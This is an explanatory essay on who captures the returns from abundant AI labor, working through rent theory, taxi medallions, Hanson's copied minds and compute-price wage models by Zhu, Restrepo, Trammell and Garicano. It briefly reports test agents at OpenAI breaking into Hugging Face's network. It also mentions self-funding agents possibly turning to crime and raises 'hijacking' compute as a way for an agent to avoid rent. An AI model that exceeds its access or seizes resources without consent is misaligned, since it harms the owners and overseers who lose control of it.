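# Who Collects the Returns When AI Labor Is Abundant: Owners of Compute, Capital and Legal Identity, or AI Agents

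## What does it mean to say that owners, not AI agents, collect the returns?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or settling an insurance claim, with little human direction. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can make copies that are as capable as the original. But a copy produces nothing until someone runs it on compute, meaning the processors, memory and power that AI models need. In a 2026 essay at Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball describes how agents being tested at OpenAI got into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still have cut the power. Most software costs almost nothing to run, but large AI models are an exception, and Ball regards their running cost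 as the only limit on their numbers that humans do not have to devise.

In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) describes agents as a technology that turns compute into labor, not as workers in their own right. Zhu argues that the supply of compute limits how much work agents can do, and that the wage for mental work depends on what compute costs. This contradicts the common view that the wage must fall to zero because copies of an agent cost almost nothing.

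The claim that owners collect the returns concerns who receives the income if AI agents can do much of the work that people now do for pay. It holds that even an agent acting on its own account would keep almost nothing, because competition among copies would push the pay for their work down to the cost of running them, and the surplus would go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce. This reasoning is much older than AI, and a good part of it comes from the economics of farmland.

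### Marginal product, free entry and rent

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. If four carpenters make 40 chairs a week and a fifth raises the total to 46, the fifth carpenter's marginal product is six chairs. In a competitive market, the wage settles near the value of those six chairs, because an employer who paid more would lose money on the last carpenter hired, and one who paid less would lose carpenters to a rival. Since the carpenters share the same saws and benches, a sixth may add only four chairs, and then the wage of all six falls. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on this kind of diminishing return. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of human work, and adding enough of it to the labor supply could push the marginal product of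 human workers below what a person needs to live on.

Saws are a complement to carpenters because better saws make a carpenter's hour worth more. A substitute takes the carpenter's place. A technology can change from one to the other. Carriages gave horses more work, but cars later replaced them. For AI labor, the complements that matter are the inputs it needs before it can produce income, such as chips, a customer or a bank account.

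Free entry means that anyone who sees a profit can enter the market, which drives profit to zero. A window cleaner who charges $50 for a job that costs $20 in time and materials will soon have competitors, and the price will fall toward $20. It stays higher only if something keeps competitors out.

Ricardo's chapter on rent in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains what happens when the supply of one input cannot grow. He supposed three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is a measure of grain) for the same labor and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population has to farm the second grade, a farmer will pay up to ten quarters to use a first-grade field, because he would still keep the 90 he could get from second-grade land rent-free. When the third grade comes into use, rent on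 the best land rises to 20 quarters and the second grade begins to earn ten. Every tenant now keeps 80 quarters, whichever field he works, and the extra yield from better land goes to its owner.

Ricardo also insisted that "a rent is paid because corn is high". If landlords gave up their rents, corn would cost the same and some farmers would be richer. Rents fall when the scarcity eases, for instance when better farming makes the third grade of land unnecessary. Ricardo used "rent" only for payments for the soil itself, not for the return on barns and drains. Here the word more broadly means income that an asset's owner receives because the asset is scarce, above what it takes to keep the asset in use. His distinction still matters for chips, since part of what a chip's owner charges only pays back the cost of making the chip.

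A licence can yield rent, just as land can. New York limits the number of its taxis through a licence called a medallion. The Heritage Foundation's *Taxicab Medallion Systems* explains that a medallion gives the right to operate a taxi, which is different from the right to drive one, and that few holders drive. Before 1979, the owners ran the cabs and shared the losses of a bad shift. According to Slate (2012), the city began that year to let owners lease out medallions by the 12-hour shift, which separated the value of the right to pick up passengers from the value of driving them. The driver now owes the lease fee whether the shift is good or bad. The Rules of the City of New York set a standard cap on that fee, covering both medallion and car, of $105 for a day shift and $115 for some night shifts. Part of the fee pays for the car and the rest is rent. Because many people can drive but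 few hold medallions, new drivers compete with existing drivers and not with medallion owners.

Buying a medallion doesn't get a driver out of this position either. The D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer notes that later buyers pay so much that they make almost no above-market profit. The gain goes to whoever held the licence when it became scarce.

### How an inventor can lose the profit

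An AI agent can bring skill to the market and still earn only a tenant's share. David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, studied a similar puzzle among inventors. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), he asked why firms that pioneer a product often earn little from it while customers, imitators and other firms benefit. To make money, an invention needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, distributors and repair services. An inventor has time to build or hire the missing assets if rivals cannot copy the invention. Once they can, the invention is no longer scarce, and the advantage passes to the firms that already control those assets.

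Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. EMI, a British electronics and record company, brought it to the United States in 1973. Teece writes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, that hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide, and that competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already had the service staff, sales force and reputation that EMI lacked. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover. The collapse was due partly to EMI's missing assets and partly to new federal controls on hospital spending,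 which had shrunk the market in 1977. EMI continued to receive some royalties.

Teece thought that the owners of complementary assets rarely take all of the profit. They can do so only if they have a complete monopoly over the asset and the invention is easy to copy. Where many firms can supply the complement, the inventor can choose among them. An agent is extremely easy to copy once many people have its weights. Compute, customers and legal standing may each be a true bottleneck or an ordinary supply with many sellers. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) adds that digital businesses often have quite weak protection against copying, and that the pioneers of broadly useful technologies, including AI, typically capture a tiny fraction of the value. A developer that keeps its weights secret is in a better position, because it decides how many copies compete.

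### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that think and work as the originals did. In his example, an upload practises contract law, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions and live on its fees. She agrees if fees are above the least she would consider worth living on. If they are far enough above it, she agrees even when the copy must begin life in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each adds to the supply of contract lawyers. Copying stops only when fees have fallen to about the lowest sum that any capable upload lawyer will accept. A few willing lawyers, provided they are too many to collude, are enough to set the wage for the whole profession, and a large fraction of the profession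 will then be copies of one person.

Copies repay their loans out of wages, so people who lend to them, or who own shares in firms that lend, receive much of what the copies earn. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell for both humans and uploads, and told his human readers, "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer." He made this conditional on people spreading their wealth over land, shares and other assets beforehand, and on a large enough part of upload wages going to loan repayments.

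Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal version of the idea, and the paper followed in 2001 as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In its simplest model, output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can replace them, U. The wage is the marginal product of labor, αY/L. As long as computers are very expensive, nobody builds machine workers, U is zero, and the wage rises with output per person. Once machine workers can pay for themselves, investors keep building them until each earns just what it costs to hold the hardware:

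wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

With interest at 5% and computer prices halving every two years, a machine worker that costs $10,000 earns at a rate of about $4,000 a year. A human who does the same work earns the same, and that wage falls as hardware gets cheaper. Meanwhile, in Hanson's illustrative numbers, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. Human incomes can also rise quickly if humans keep a fixed share of the capital. Human wages recover only if people with money place a special value on services that a human must perform.

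In Hanson's model, investors have to recover what they spend on a machine worker. Hanson notes that they can do so either by owning the machine or by lending to one that nobody owns, which then repays the debt. The wage is the same in both cases, so legal freedom does not by itself give the machine a surplus.

Hanson (2016) extended the scenario to a whole society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em*. He estimated that once about a thousand people have become ems that compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. In his scenario, wages make up a larger share of world income than they do today, but much of each wage pays for hardware. Humans live comfortably at the edges of this society.

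The factor of four leaves room for some surplus, but a commenter at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, disputed it. The commenter argued that any em earning more than the cost of its processor time would lose the job to a copy willing to work for a cent less, and that no contract would restrain a copy whose alternative was death. Hanson replied that each "clan", meaning all the copies of one person, has to recover the cost of training and marketing, so it contracts with its members for a share of their wages and forbids them to accept too little. Clans that fail to do this go bankrupt. The surplus then belongs to the clan, which may or may not spend it on its members' leisure. They disagree over whether copies can hold together as a cartel. For his baseline, Hanson assumed that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", in a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in a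 review at Econlib.

### From copied minds to self-funding agents

Caplan had earlier summarized Hanson's conclusion as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" in a post at Econlib (2011). Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output, while the economist Julian Simon expected growing populations to become richer. Caplan explained that robots would have to live on their wages, whereas humans would own land, capital and the robots. Readers objected that many humans own very little of any of these, and that rents on land would soar. They were right that the outcome depends on ownership. As Dourado summarizes Hanson's view in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, anyone without capital lives at subsistence. That would include a human with no assets but not a machine that owned a data center.

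The result does not depend on copying human brains. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. It finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same work, which is what that compute would earn in its next best use.

Ball's essay applies the idea to agents that have no owner and pay their own compute bills. Ball writes that some of them will do gig work on platforms such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where competition will probably push pay down to "subsistence". They would then look for better margins elsewhere, including in crime. Ball offers this as a suspicion, without a model or data, and is very unsure how many such agents could support themselves. These agents would also be worse off than the uploads in Hanson's economy, which can borrow, sign contracts and own property, because they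 start with no recognized identity and would have to find customers and pay suppliers without one.

### The argument in steps

An asset-less agent is an AI agent that acts for itself and owns no compute, capital, accounts or legal identity. An agent-hour is the output an AI agent delivers in what a human would call one hour of work.

1. Whoever holds an agent's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so the agent's skill is not scarce.
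2. Every working copy needs compute, and compute costs money.
3. Entry is free: many parties hold equally capable weights, they do not collude, and they add copies wherever a job pays more than it costs to do.
4. Competition therefore pushes the price of an agent-hour down to the cost of supplying it.
5. Selling the work also takes other complements, such as access to customers, a bank account and legal standing. Some of these do not multiply as agents do, and their owners can charge rent.
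6. An asset-less agent owns neither compute nor any of the other complements.

An AI agent that owns no assets pays out nearly everything it earns. The surplus from its work goes to the owners of the scarce inputs used alongside its labor or, if none of those inputs is scarce, to buyers through lower prices.

The agent's margin is then close to zero. This margin is what buyers pay for an agent-hour minus the cost of compute and of any borrowed name or account. This raises the questions of what an agent without assets can lawfully do to increase its margin, in particular whether it can save or borrow enough to become an owner, and whether hijacking helps. Hijacking means gaining the use of an asset without its owner's consent, either by theft from outside or by diversion from inside. An agent that runs on hijacked compute pays no rent for it.

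## Why would an AI agent's pay fall to the cost of its compute?

A company that needs its contracts checked can pay a person or run an AI agent, and it will normally choose whichever costs less for the same result. Zhu builds a theory of wages on this choice. Since an agent turns compute into labor, an hour of its work costs as much as the compute that goes into it. That cost, compared with a person's, depends on three quantities:

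- the rental rate of compute, r_c, which is the market price of one processor for one hour
- the compute intensity, k, which is the number of processor-hours that go into one agent-hour
- the productivity ratio, λ, which is the number of agent-hours that replace one human hour

### A ceiling on the human wage

To replace one human hour, an employer needs λ agent-hours, and each of them takes k processor-hours at a price of r_c. On tasks where agents can stand in for people, the human wage W_H therefore has a ceiling:

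W_H ≤ λ · k · r_c

Suppose a person checks contracts twice as fast as an agent (λ = 2), an agent-hour takes one processor-hour (k = 1), and a processor rents for $2 an hour. Agents can then do an hour's worth of human work for $4.

Zhu's proof compares the cost of a person with the cost of an agent. If the person costs less, say $3 an hour, employers hire only people for the task, and the agents have no effect on the wage, which is below the $4 ceiling. If the person costs more, say $20, employers use only agents, so nobody earns $20 an hour for the task. If people and agents both do the task, their costs must be equal, because employers would otherwise switch to the cheaper of the two. The wage is then exactly $4. More applicants would not lower it, because they would replace some agents, whose processors would go to other uses.

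The ceiling applies to tasks, and most jobs contain several kinds. In Zhu's illustration, agents can take over work that fills about 80% of a junior paralegal's time but only 30% of a senior litigator's. The paralegal's pay falls toward the ceiling, while the litigator's may rise because planning a case and appearing in court become more valuable when document review is cheap. Zhu also concedes that people can earn a premium for trust, legal accountability or physical presence, which the formula leaves out.

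Few tasks allow a straight swap at a fixed rate, so Zhu adds a version for imperfect substitutes. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily employers shift between people and agents when their relative cost changes. If the two kinds of labor have equal weight in production, then

W_H / (k · r_c) = (L_A / L_H)^(1/σ)

where L_A is the number of agent-hours in use and L_H the number of human hours. With 100 agent-hours for every human hour and σ = 2, a person earns ten times what an agent-hour costs. With σ = 10, when switching is much easier, the person earns only about 1.6 times as much. An agent-hour costs k · r_c in both cases. Being hard to replace raises the person's pay but does nothing for the agent's.

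### The ceiling at late-2026 prices

Zhu put numbers into the formula using the Nvidia H100, a processor that many companies rent to run AI models. In 2024, large cloud companies charged $2 to $5 an hour for one on demand, while multi-year contracts came to about $1.50 an hour. Zhu used a price of $2 an hour. Zhu assumed that an agent-hour needs one H100-hour for a leading model, within an estimated range of 0.5 to 2, and 0.05 H100-hours for a small model on a simple task.

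An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in the week to November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates, though these two figures come from different samples and slightly different dates. These prices change the ceiling as follows.

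| Case | r_c = $2.00 (2024) | r_c = $2.74 (October 2026, completed rentals) | r_c = $2.95 (late November 2026) | r_c = $3.53 (October 2026, advertised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, λ = 1 | $2.00 | $2.74 | $2.95 | $3.53 |
| Leading model, λ = 2 | $4.00 | $5.48 | $5.90 | $7.06 |
| Small model, λ = 1 | $0.10 | $0.14 | $0.15 | $0.18 |

At $2.95 an hour, a 40-hour week pays $118. The increase over the 2024 column overstates how much rents rose, because that column uses $2 an hour, which was the bottom of the on-demand range at the time.

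The other two inputs, λ and k, are much less certain than the rent. Zhu bases λ on studies in which people saved 14–40% of their time by using AI tools, which is little evidence of how many hours an agent needs when it works alone. Zhu also defines k as the compute behind one hour of a senior professional's output, so k already includes the comparison with a person, and the rows with λ = 1 are safer.

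The newer Nvidia B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in the same November week, according to EconoTimes. It lowers the cost of an agent-hour only if it does at least 3.2 times the work of an H100.

Rents and the price of AI work can also move in opposite directions. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that processor rents and the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI developers bill by, did so during 2026. The formula allows for this because cost depends on k as well as r_c. If better software halves k while rents rise by a third, an agent-hour becomes a third cheaper. Rents may not keep rising, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026.

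### From the human wage to the agent's own pay

Zhu focuses on what people earn and simply defines an agent's wage as the cost of its compute, k · r_c. But an agent selling its labor on its own account can charge more than that cost, and the difference is its whole income. Whether any difference remains depends on whether competitors can freely enter the market.

If an AI agent settles insurance claims as fast as a human handler who costs $20 an hour, buyers will at first pay almost $20 for an hour of its work. The agent rents an H100 for $2.95 an hour and keeps about $17. Anyone else with the same weights can do the same, so a newcomer can take its customers by charging $15, and another can then charge $10. Even at $2.96, a seller gains a cent an hour by starting one more copy, which adds up to $10,000 an hour across a million copies. At $2.95, the price only covers the compute, so sellers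 have no reason to add more copies.

Some sellers must also pay for the right to use the weights. Zhu treats this payment as a markup on the cost of compute. If ℓ is the licence fee per agent-hour, free entry brings the price of an agent-hour, w_A, to

w_A = k · r_c + ℓ

The fee ℓ is zero when equally good weights are free to download. A fee above zero also raises the ceiling on the human wage, because an employer who replaces a person has to pay it too. With a fee of $5 and λ = 1, the ceiling in late November would have been $7.95 instead of $2.95.

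The agent now has revenue but no margin. An agent that kept one H100 busy for a year would take in about $25,800 and pay all of it to the processor's owner. A margin of one cent an hour would leave it $88. This assumes that buyers trust the agent as much as any other seller and that it pays nobody for the use of a name or an account. If buyers trust it less or it has to pay such fees, and its rivals are established companies with neither handicap, it loses money at the market price.

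In the claims example, the insurers gain because they now pay $2.95 for work that used to cost them $20. The agent's margin is zero in this case, and it is also zero when processors are scarce. Newcomers then bid up r_c until compute costs as much as buyers will pay for the work, and the gain goes to the owners of the processors.

Better software doesn't help the agent for long. Zhu notes that if k falls at a steady rate while rents stay the same, the ceiling on wages falls toward zero. If k halved every year, an agent-hour that costs $2.95 today would cost nine cents in five years. The agent would pay less for compute, but so would its competitors, who would pass the saving on to buyers.

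### Why the price cannot stay below the cost of compute

If w_A fell to $2 an hour while an H100 still rented for $2.95, every agent on a rented processor would lose 95 cents an hour. An agent without savings could not pay for its next hour, so its processor would go to someone who could. An agent that owned its processor would also stop working, because it could earn more by renting the processor out for $2.95. With fewer agents offering the work, w_A would recover.

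The price of an AI agent's work can temporarily fall below the cost of its compute. Until its contract expires, a company that has paid for a year of compute and cannot resell it will accept any price that covers its remaining costs. A developer may also sell at a loss to win customers, but only while its money lasts.

This argument assumes that compute has other paying uses, as it does in Restrepo's economy, where AI can do all valuable work. Each kind of work takes an amount α of compute, and the economy has a limited total Q to divide among them. One more unit of compute adds A to output, and in a competitive market A is also the price of that unit. Work done by AI then costs A · α, which is k · r_c in different notation.

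The price of compute also determines human pay. When people work, they free compute for other uses, and Restrepo values each skill by the compute needed to replace it in the task where replacing it takes the most. If replacing a translator for an hour takes three processor-hours, and each processor-hour would add $3 to output elsewhere, the translator earns $9 an hour. Wages therefore do not fall to zero even when AI can do everything.

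Some work may stay with people. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does all kinds of it, with or without people alongside. Supplementary work can remain fixed in amount without holding back growth. People may keep those jobs, but they earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise the work would be automated. In his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo also considers sport and art that audiences value because a human performs them. He concludes that even an art form everybody treasured would provide growing wages for only a few people.

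Restrepo and Zhu both dispute the common objection that comparative advantage should protect people. In Ricardo's theory of trade, a country gains by specializing in what it does relatively well, even if its partner is better at everything. Restrepo replies that a large enough partner need not specialize. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and left the other half to people, AI's half would grow with the supply of compute while the people's half stayed the same. Zhu replies that comparative advantage determines who does which task, but compute still sets the price.

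While wages level off, output keeps growing with compute. When AI does every kind of work, labor's share of all income is

labor's share = S / (Q + S)

where S is the compute that would replace all human workers together. If S and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen. The share tends to zero as compute grows without limit, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

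That limit may be far off. Restrepo values human work at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second per person, based on estimates for the brain, and puts the capacity of all current computers at about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion people equal 8,000 times that capacity. Brain estimates are a rough proxy for the compute AI needs to do a job, so the figure could be far too high or too low. Scarce skills can also earn more than their compute value until AI can do all of a worker's tasks. If algorithms are the constraint on automation, that premium disappears suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task.

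In Restrepo's economic model, AI agents earn nothing, and the income from compute goes to its owners. The model assumes that the knowledge of how to turn compute into work is free to everyone, so it includes no licence fees and cannot show how much a developer with secret weights would earn.

### Could human wages fall below subsistence?

In Restrepo's model, average wages are at least as high with AGI as without it, though some workers can still lose. Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative part of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before it arrived. If that were worth more than their current wages, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also depends on land, the people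 in the zone have to compete for it with everyone outside, so they may produce less than they did before.

This kind of scarcity produces diminishing returns, which is why Epoch AI warns that AGI could push wages below subsistence. An agent keeps working as long as its wage covers its compute, so wages can settle at a level too low to pay for the food and housing a person needs to live.

The economist Philip Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines when this would happen. Under constant returns to scale, doubling all workers and machines doubles output. If machines are also perfect substitutes for people, adding them leaves the human wage where it was. Under decreasing returns, the wage falls. One of Trammell's examples, simplified by counting each machine as one worker, is

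Y = √(N + L)

where Y is output, N is the number of machine workers and L the number of people. With 100 people and no machines, output is 10 and each person's marginal product is 0.05. With 9,900 machines added, output rises to 100 but the marginal product drops to 0.005. Suppose that land is the input that does not grow and that its owners receive whatever is left after wages. They get 50 of the 100 units, the machines earn 49.5 for whoever owns them or rents them their hardware, and the people get 0.5. Before the machines came, the people had 5.

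Trammell doubts that decreasing returns are strong, because payments for natural resources make up a small part of today's economy. Trammell therefore considers constant returns a fair approximation near current conditions. But an economy with a hundred machine workers for every person would be far from those conditions, so the argument offers only modest reassurance.

Wages can also collapse under constant returns. In another of Trammell's examples, investors can put capital either into tools for people or into production that needs no workers. If automated production becomes productive enough, they stop buying tools for people, and wages fall toward zero. Improvements in those tools can offset this if they come fast enough.

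A commenter on the post, who had recently published an article on AGI and wages, replied that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly those in the article, and thought them fairly plausible. The two agree on the economics but disagree about how likely the conditions are.

Trammell also explains why someone might still hire a human when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Under constant returns, that kilowatt-hour can produce many valuable things, so the power plant's owners will charge a lot for it. High prices for power or compute therefore protect human wages, but they don't help an agent that has to buy them.

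### When the price stays above cost

An AI agent's pay falls all the way to the cost of its compute only if the agents are identical copies, new sellers can enter freely, many sellers compete, and buyers do not care which seller does the work. Real markets will often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Zhu, for example, describes ownership of model weights as often monopolistic.

Suppose one developer's model needs one processor-hour for a job that takes the best freely available model three hours. At $2.95 an hour, the free model can do the job for $8.85, so a seller using the better model can charge almost that much while spending only $2.95 on compute. The difference of nearly $5.90 is a rent, like the rent on Ricardo's best field. It goes to the developer, who can set the licence fee just below $5.90 and still find sellers willing to use the model. The agent that does the work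 gets none of it unless it holds the only copy of its own weights. However, an agent that works out a cheaper method for itself can earn a margin until its rivals discover the method too.

If a single company holds the only weights that can settle insurance claims, it decides how many copies run. It can charge almost $20 an hour, because insurers would otherwise pay a human handler $20, and at that price the handlers' wage hardly falls. Entry can also be closed when nobody has a better model. If a government limited the number of AI agents through permits, the permit holders would collect the difference between an agent's pay and the cost of its compute, as owners of taxi medallions do. Zhu adds that the formula needs a markup when one firm controls compute, when chip owners also supply the models, or when governments ration chips. Whoever controls the chips collects that markup.

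Entry also takes time, because someone has to notice the work, start the copies and find the customers. If rivals needed 100 hours to reach the claims market, the first agent would earn about $1,700 on each processor it ran. The price eventually settles where the margin is zero, but an agent that is often first could earn more than that. It could still run only as many copies as it could pay for.

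A million agents under one developer's control are a single seller, and the developer has no reason to let them undercut each other. Agents that act for themselves might try to fix prices by agreement. Copies of one model reason alike, so they might find it easier to agree on a price of, say, $10. But each would profit from charging $9.99, and so would any company that ran the same weights as an ordinary tool. To hold, the agreement would have to include everyone with an equally capable model or exclude outsiders from the market. Hanson proposed that a clan of copied minds could enforce a minimum wage by contract, but agents that courts do not recognize could not rely on such a contract. If a cartel did hold, the surplus would go first to whoever enforced it.

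Reputation gives buyers a reason to pay one seller more than another. If a model is known to be good at contracts, every seller that can prove it runs that model benefits. A record of honest dealing, though, belongs to a particular name or account. Two agents with the same weights may be equally skilled, but only one may have delivered on time for three years. If a company owns the name, the company receives the extra pay.

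An agent could build a track record of its own, but competition reduces the gain from this too. Suppose a good record takes 1,000 hours of work to establish and then adds $1 to the price of each of the next 2,000 hours. New sellers would accept a loss of up to $2 an hour at the start because they expect to earn the $2,000 back later. If compute costs $2.95 an hour, they would work for as little as 95 cents an hour. A company can cover these losses from its capital, but an agent with no savings has to borrow the money or go without the record.

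## When does the surplus go to owners of compute, and when to owners of the work?

Competition can leave an AI agent with no margin. Buyers then get part of the value of its work when prices fall, and the rest can go to the owners of compute or to whoever controls the work that the agent needs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how AI changes the way firms organize mental work. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) simplifies that model and uses it to work out which owners get paid.

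### A model with three prices

In the model, mental work consists of solving problems, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth 0. AI solves a share z of the problems it tries. If z is 0.8, an agent that tries one problem produces 0.8 in value on average.

An opportunity is a paid, well-defined piece of work that an AI agent can take on. For each agent it runs, a firm needs one opportunity, which costs p*, and one unit of compute, which costs r*. The asterisks mark prices that balance supply and demand. Free entry leaves firms no profit, so the two prices add up to what an agent produces:

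p* + r* = z

The third price is the human wage, which depends on how many problems a person can solve. In the model, every firm can use the same AI without paying a licence fee, so it leaves out a developer with secret weights, who could also claim part of the 0.8.

### More work than compute

When there are more opportunities than agents and people can take on, some go unused, so nobody has to pay for one and p* is zero. Firms compete for compute instead, which raises its rent r* to 0.8, the value of everything an agent can produce, and the surplus goes to the owners of compute. Ide and Talamàs call compute "abundant" in this case because there is more of it than people can work with, while Garicano calls it scarce because there is too little of it for all the opportunities.

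People stay employed in this economy because their time saves compute. Suppose each agent or person tries one problem a day, and answering a question takes half a day. Ten agents together fail on two problems a day, so one person has just enough time to answer their questions. If she can solve every problem, the team produces 10, pays 8 for compute and leaves 2 for her, compared with the 1 she would produce alone.

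People who know less than the AI can ask it for help. Four people who can each solve half of their problems have two questions a day between them. With an agent to answer them, the four produce 3.2 together, pay 0.8 for its compute and keep 0.6 each instead of 0.5. Someone exactly as capable as the AI earns 0.8, which is what the compute that could replace them costs. This is another form of Zhu's ceiling.

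An agent also has to be about as good as the best AI on the market. Owners of compute can switch it from one model to another within moments, so its price depends on what the best model can do with it. If that model solves 80% of its problems, an agent that solves 70% with the same compute loses a tenth of the value of a solved problem on every attempt. Ide and Talamàs find that weaker models stay in use only if they need much less compute.

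### More compute than work

Now suppose there is compute for 150 agents but only 100 opportunities. Compute owners would rather rent cheaply than leave their compute idle, so they undercut one another until r* is zero. Firms compete for opportunities instead and bid p* up to 0.8, so the surplus goes to whoever owns the work. In reality the rent would stop falling at the cost of electricity, which the model leaves out.

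In this case, human workers who know less than the AI lose their jobs. An agent can do their work on compute that costs nothing, so hiring them no longer saves anything. People who know more than the AI still handle the problems it cannot solve, but those problems become fewer as z rises.

Free compute would not give an agent without assets any surplus. Every copy could run at no cost, so they would all bid for the same 100 opportunities, and an agent would have to pay 0.8 for a piece of work that brings in 0.8.

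### Work that needs a person

Some work requires a human to exercise judgment, take responsibility or do something physical. AI cannot finish this work alone, so the equation p* + r* = z no longer applies. If compute is plentiful and opportunities outnumber the people available to take part, both are free and all the income goes to people. Garicano expects their wages to move closer together, since deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable, free assistant.

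Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", and by 2017 models such as CheXNet beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which keep a person involved in every case.

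In Ide and Talamàs's model, the same stock of compute rents for 0.8 per unit if AI can work alone and for nothing if AI can only advise, because some of the compute then goes unused. Limiting AI to advice helps the least knowledgeable people, who get cheap advice and no longer compete with AI for routine work. It hurts the most knowledgeable, who can no longer direct teams of agents. In the model, a rule requiring a human to take part in every job would therefore shift income away from compute owners and top experts and reduce total output.

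People earn money from the requirement only while they are in short supply. If people outnumbered opportunities, they would compete for the work, and its owners could again charge for access.

### Where the agent stands

The agent itself receives no payment in any of these cases. When it works alone, it produces 0.8, all of which goes to the owners of compute and of opportunities. When a person has to take part, that person gets the income.

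In both models, people own the compute. An agent that owned a unit would collect r* like any other owner, whether it ran on the unit itself or rented it out. It would earn 0.8 while compute was scarce. Once compute outgrew the available work, it would earn nothing from the unit and would do better to own opportunities.

### When anyone can create work

Ide and Talamàs do not explain where opportunities come from. Garicano adds this step by letting anyone create one at a cost C. An insurer may have thousands of old claims that nobody has looked at. Before an agent can settle them, someone has to collect the documents, define what counts as a correct decision, arrange to check the results and make it safe to pay for them. Garicano calls this the "packaging cost". With free entry, the price of an opportunity is

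p* = C if C is less than z, and p* = z otherwise

Suppose z is 0.8 and C is 0.3. If opportunities sold for 0.5, anyone could create one and gain 0.2, so people would keep creating them until the price fell to 0.3. By then there is enough work to use all the compute, and r* is 0.5. The sellers of opportunities receive 0.3, which only covers what they spent, so the surplus of 0.5 goes to the owners of compute.

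Now suppose C is 0.9. Creating an opportunity would cost more than the 0.8 an agent can produce from it, so nobody creates any. If there is more compute than existing opportunities can use, r* is zero and p* is 0.8. Those who already own an opportunity receive the whole 0.8, which is all rent for anyone who got the opportunity for free.

When packaging is cheap, the owners of work earn a rent only if something keeps others from creating more work. If C is 0.3 but one hospital group holds all the records that an agent needs, the group can limit the number of opportunities and charge 0.8 for each, earning a rent of 0.5 at the expense of the owners of compute. A platform that controls access to customers can do the same.

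Garicano assumes that every opportunity costs the same to create. If some cost 0.1 and others 0.3, and the economy needs both kinds to keep its compute busy, they all sell for 0.3. The owner of an opportunity that cost 0.1 then earns a rent of 0.2, as the owner of more fertile land does in Ricardo's theory of rent.

Cheaper packaging raises the price of compute. If C falls from 0.3 to 0.1, r* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Garicano welcomes this because people who save compute earn more when it is expensive. Garicano recommends better access to data, clearer liability and easier ways to verify and pay for work. In this account, less skilled people become redundant only if AI can work alone, compute outgrows the available work and new work costs too much to create. For an agent without assets, cheaper packaging only shifts some of its revenue from the owners of work to the owners of compute.

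If agents also do the packaging, its cost depends on the price of compute. Suppose each opportunity takes 0.6 units of compute to create and one unit to work on. Then 1.6 · r* = 0.8, which gives r* = 0.5 and p* = 0.3, the same prices as before. But now the 0.3 also pays for compute, so the owners of compute receive the entire 0.8.

### Can compute stay scarce?

Garicano treats the amount of compute as fixed, but a high r* encourages companies to build more. Suppose supplying a unit of compute costs 0.2 and creating an opportunity costs 0.3. An agent that produces 0.8 then costs 0.5 to put to work, so companies expand both compute and opportunities. If buyers value each additional solved problem less than the one before, the price of a solved problem falls from 1 until the profit is gone, at 0.625. At that price, neither the owners of compute nor the owners of opportunities earn a rent, and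 the gain goes to buyers.

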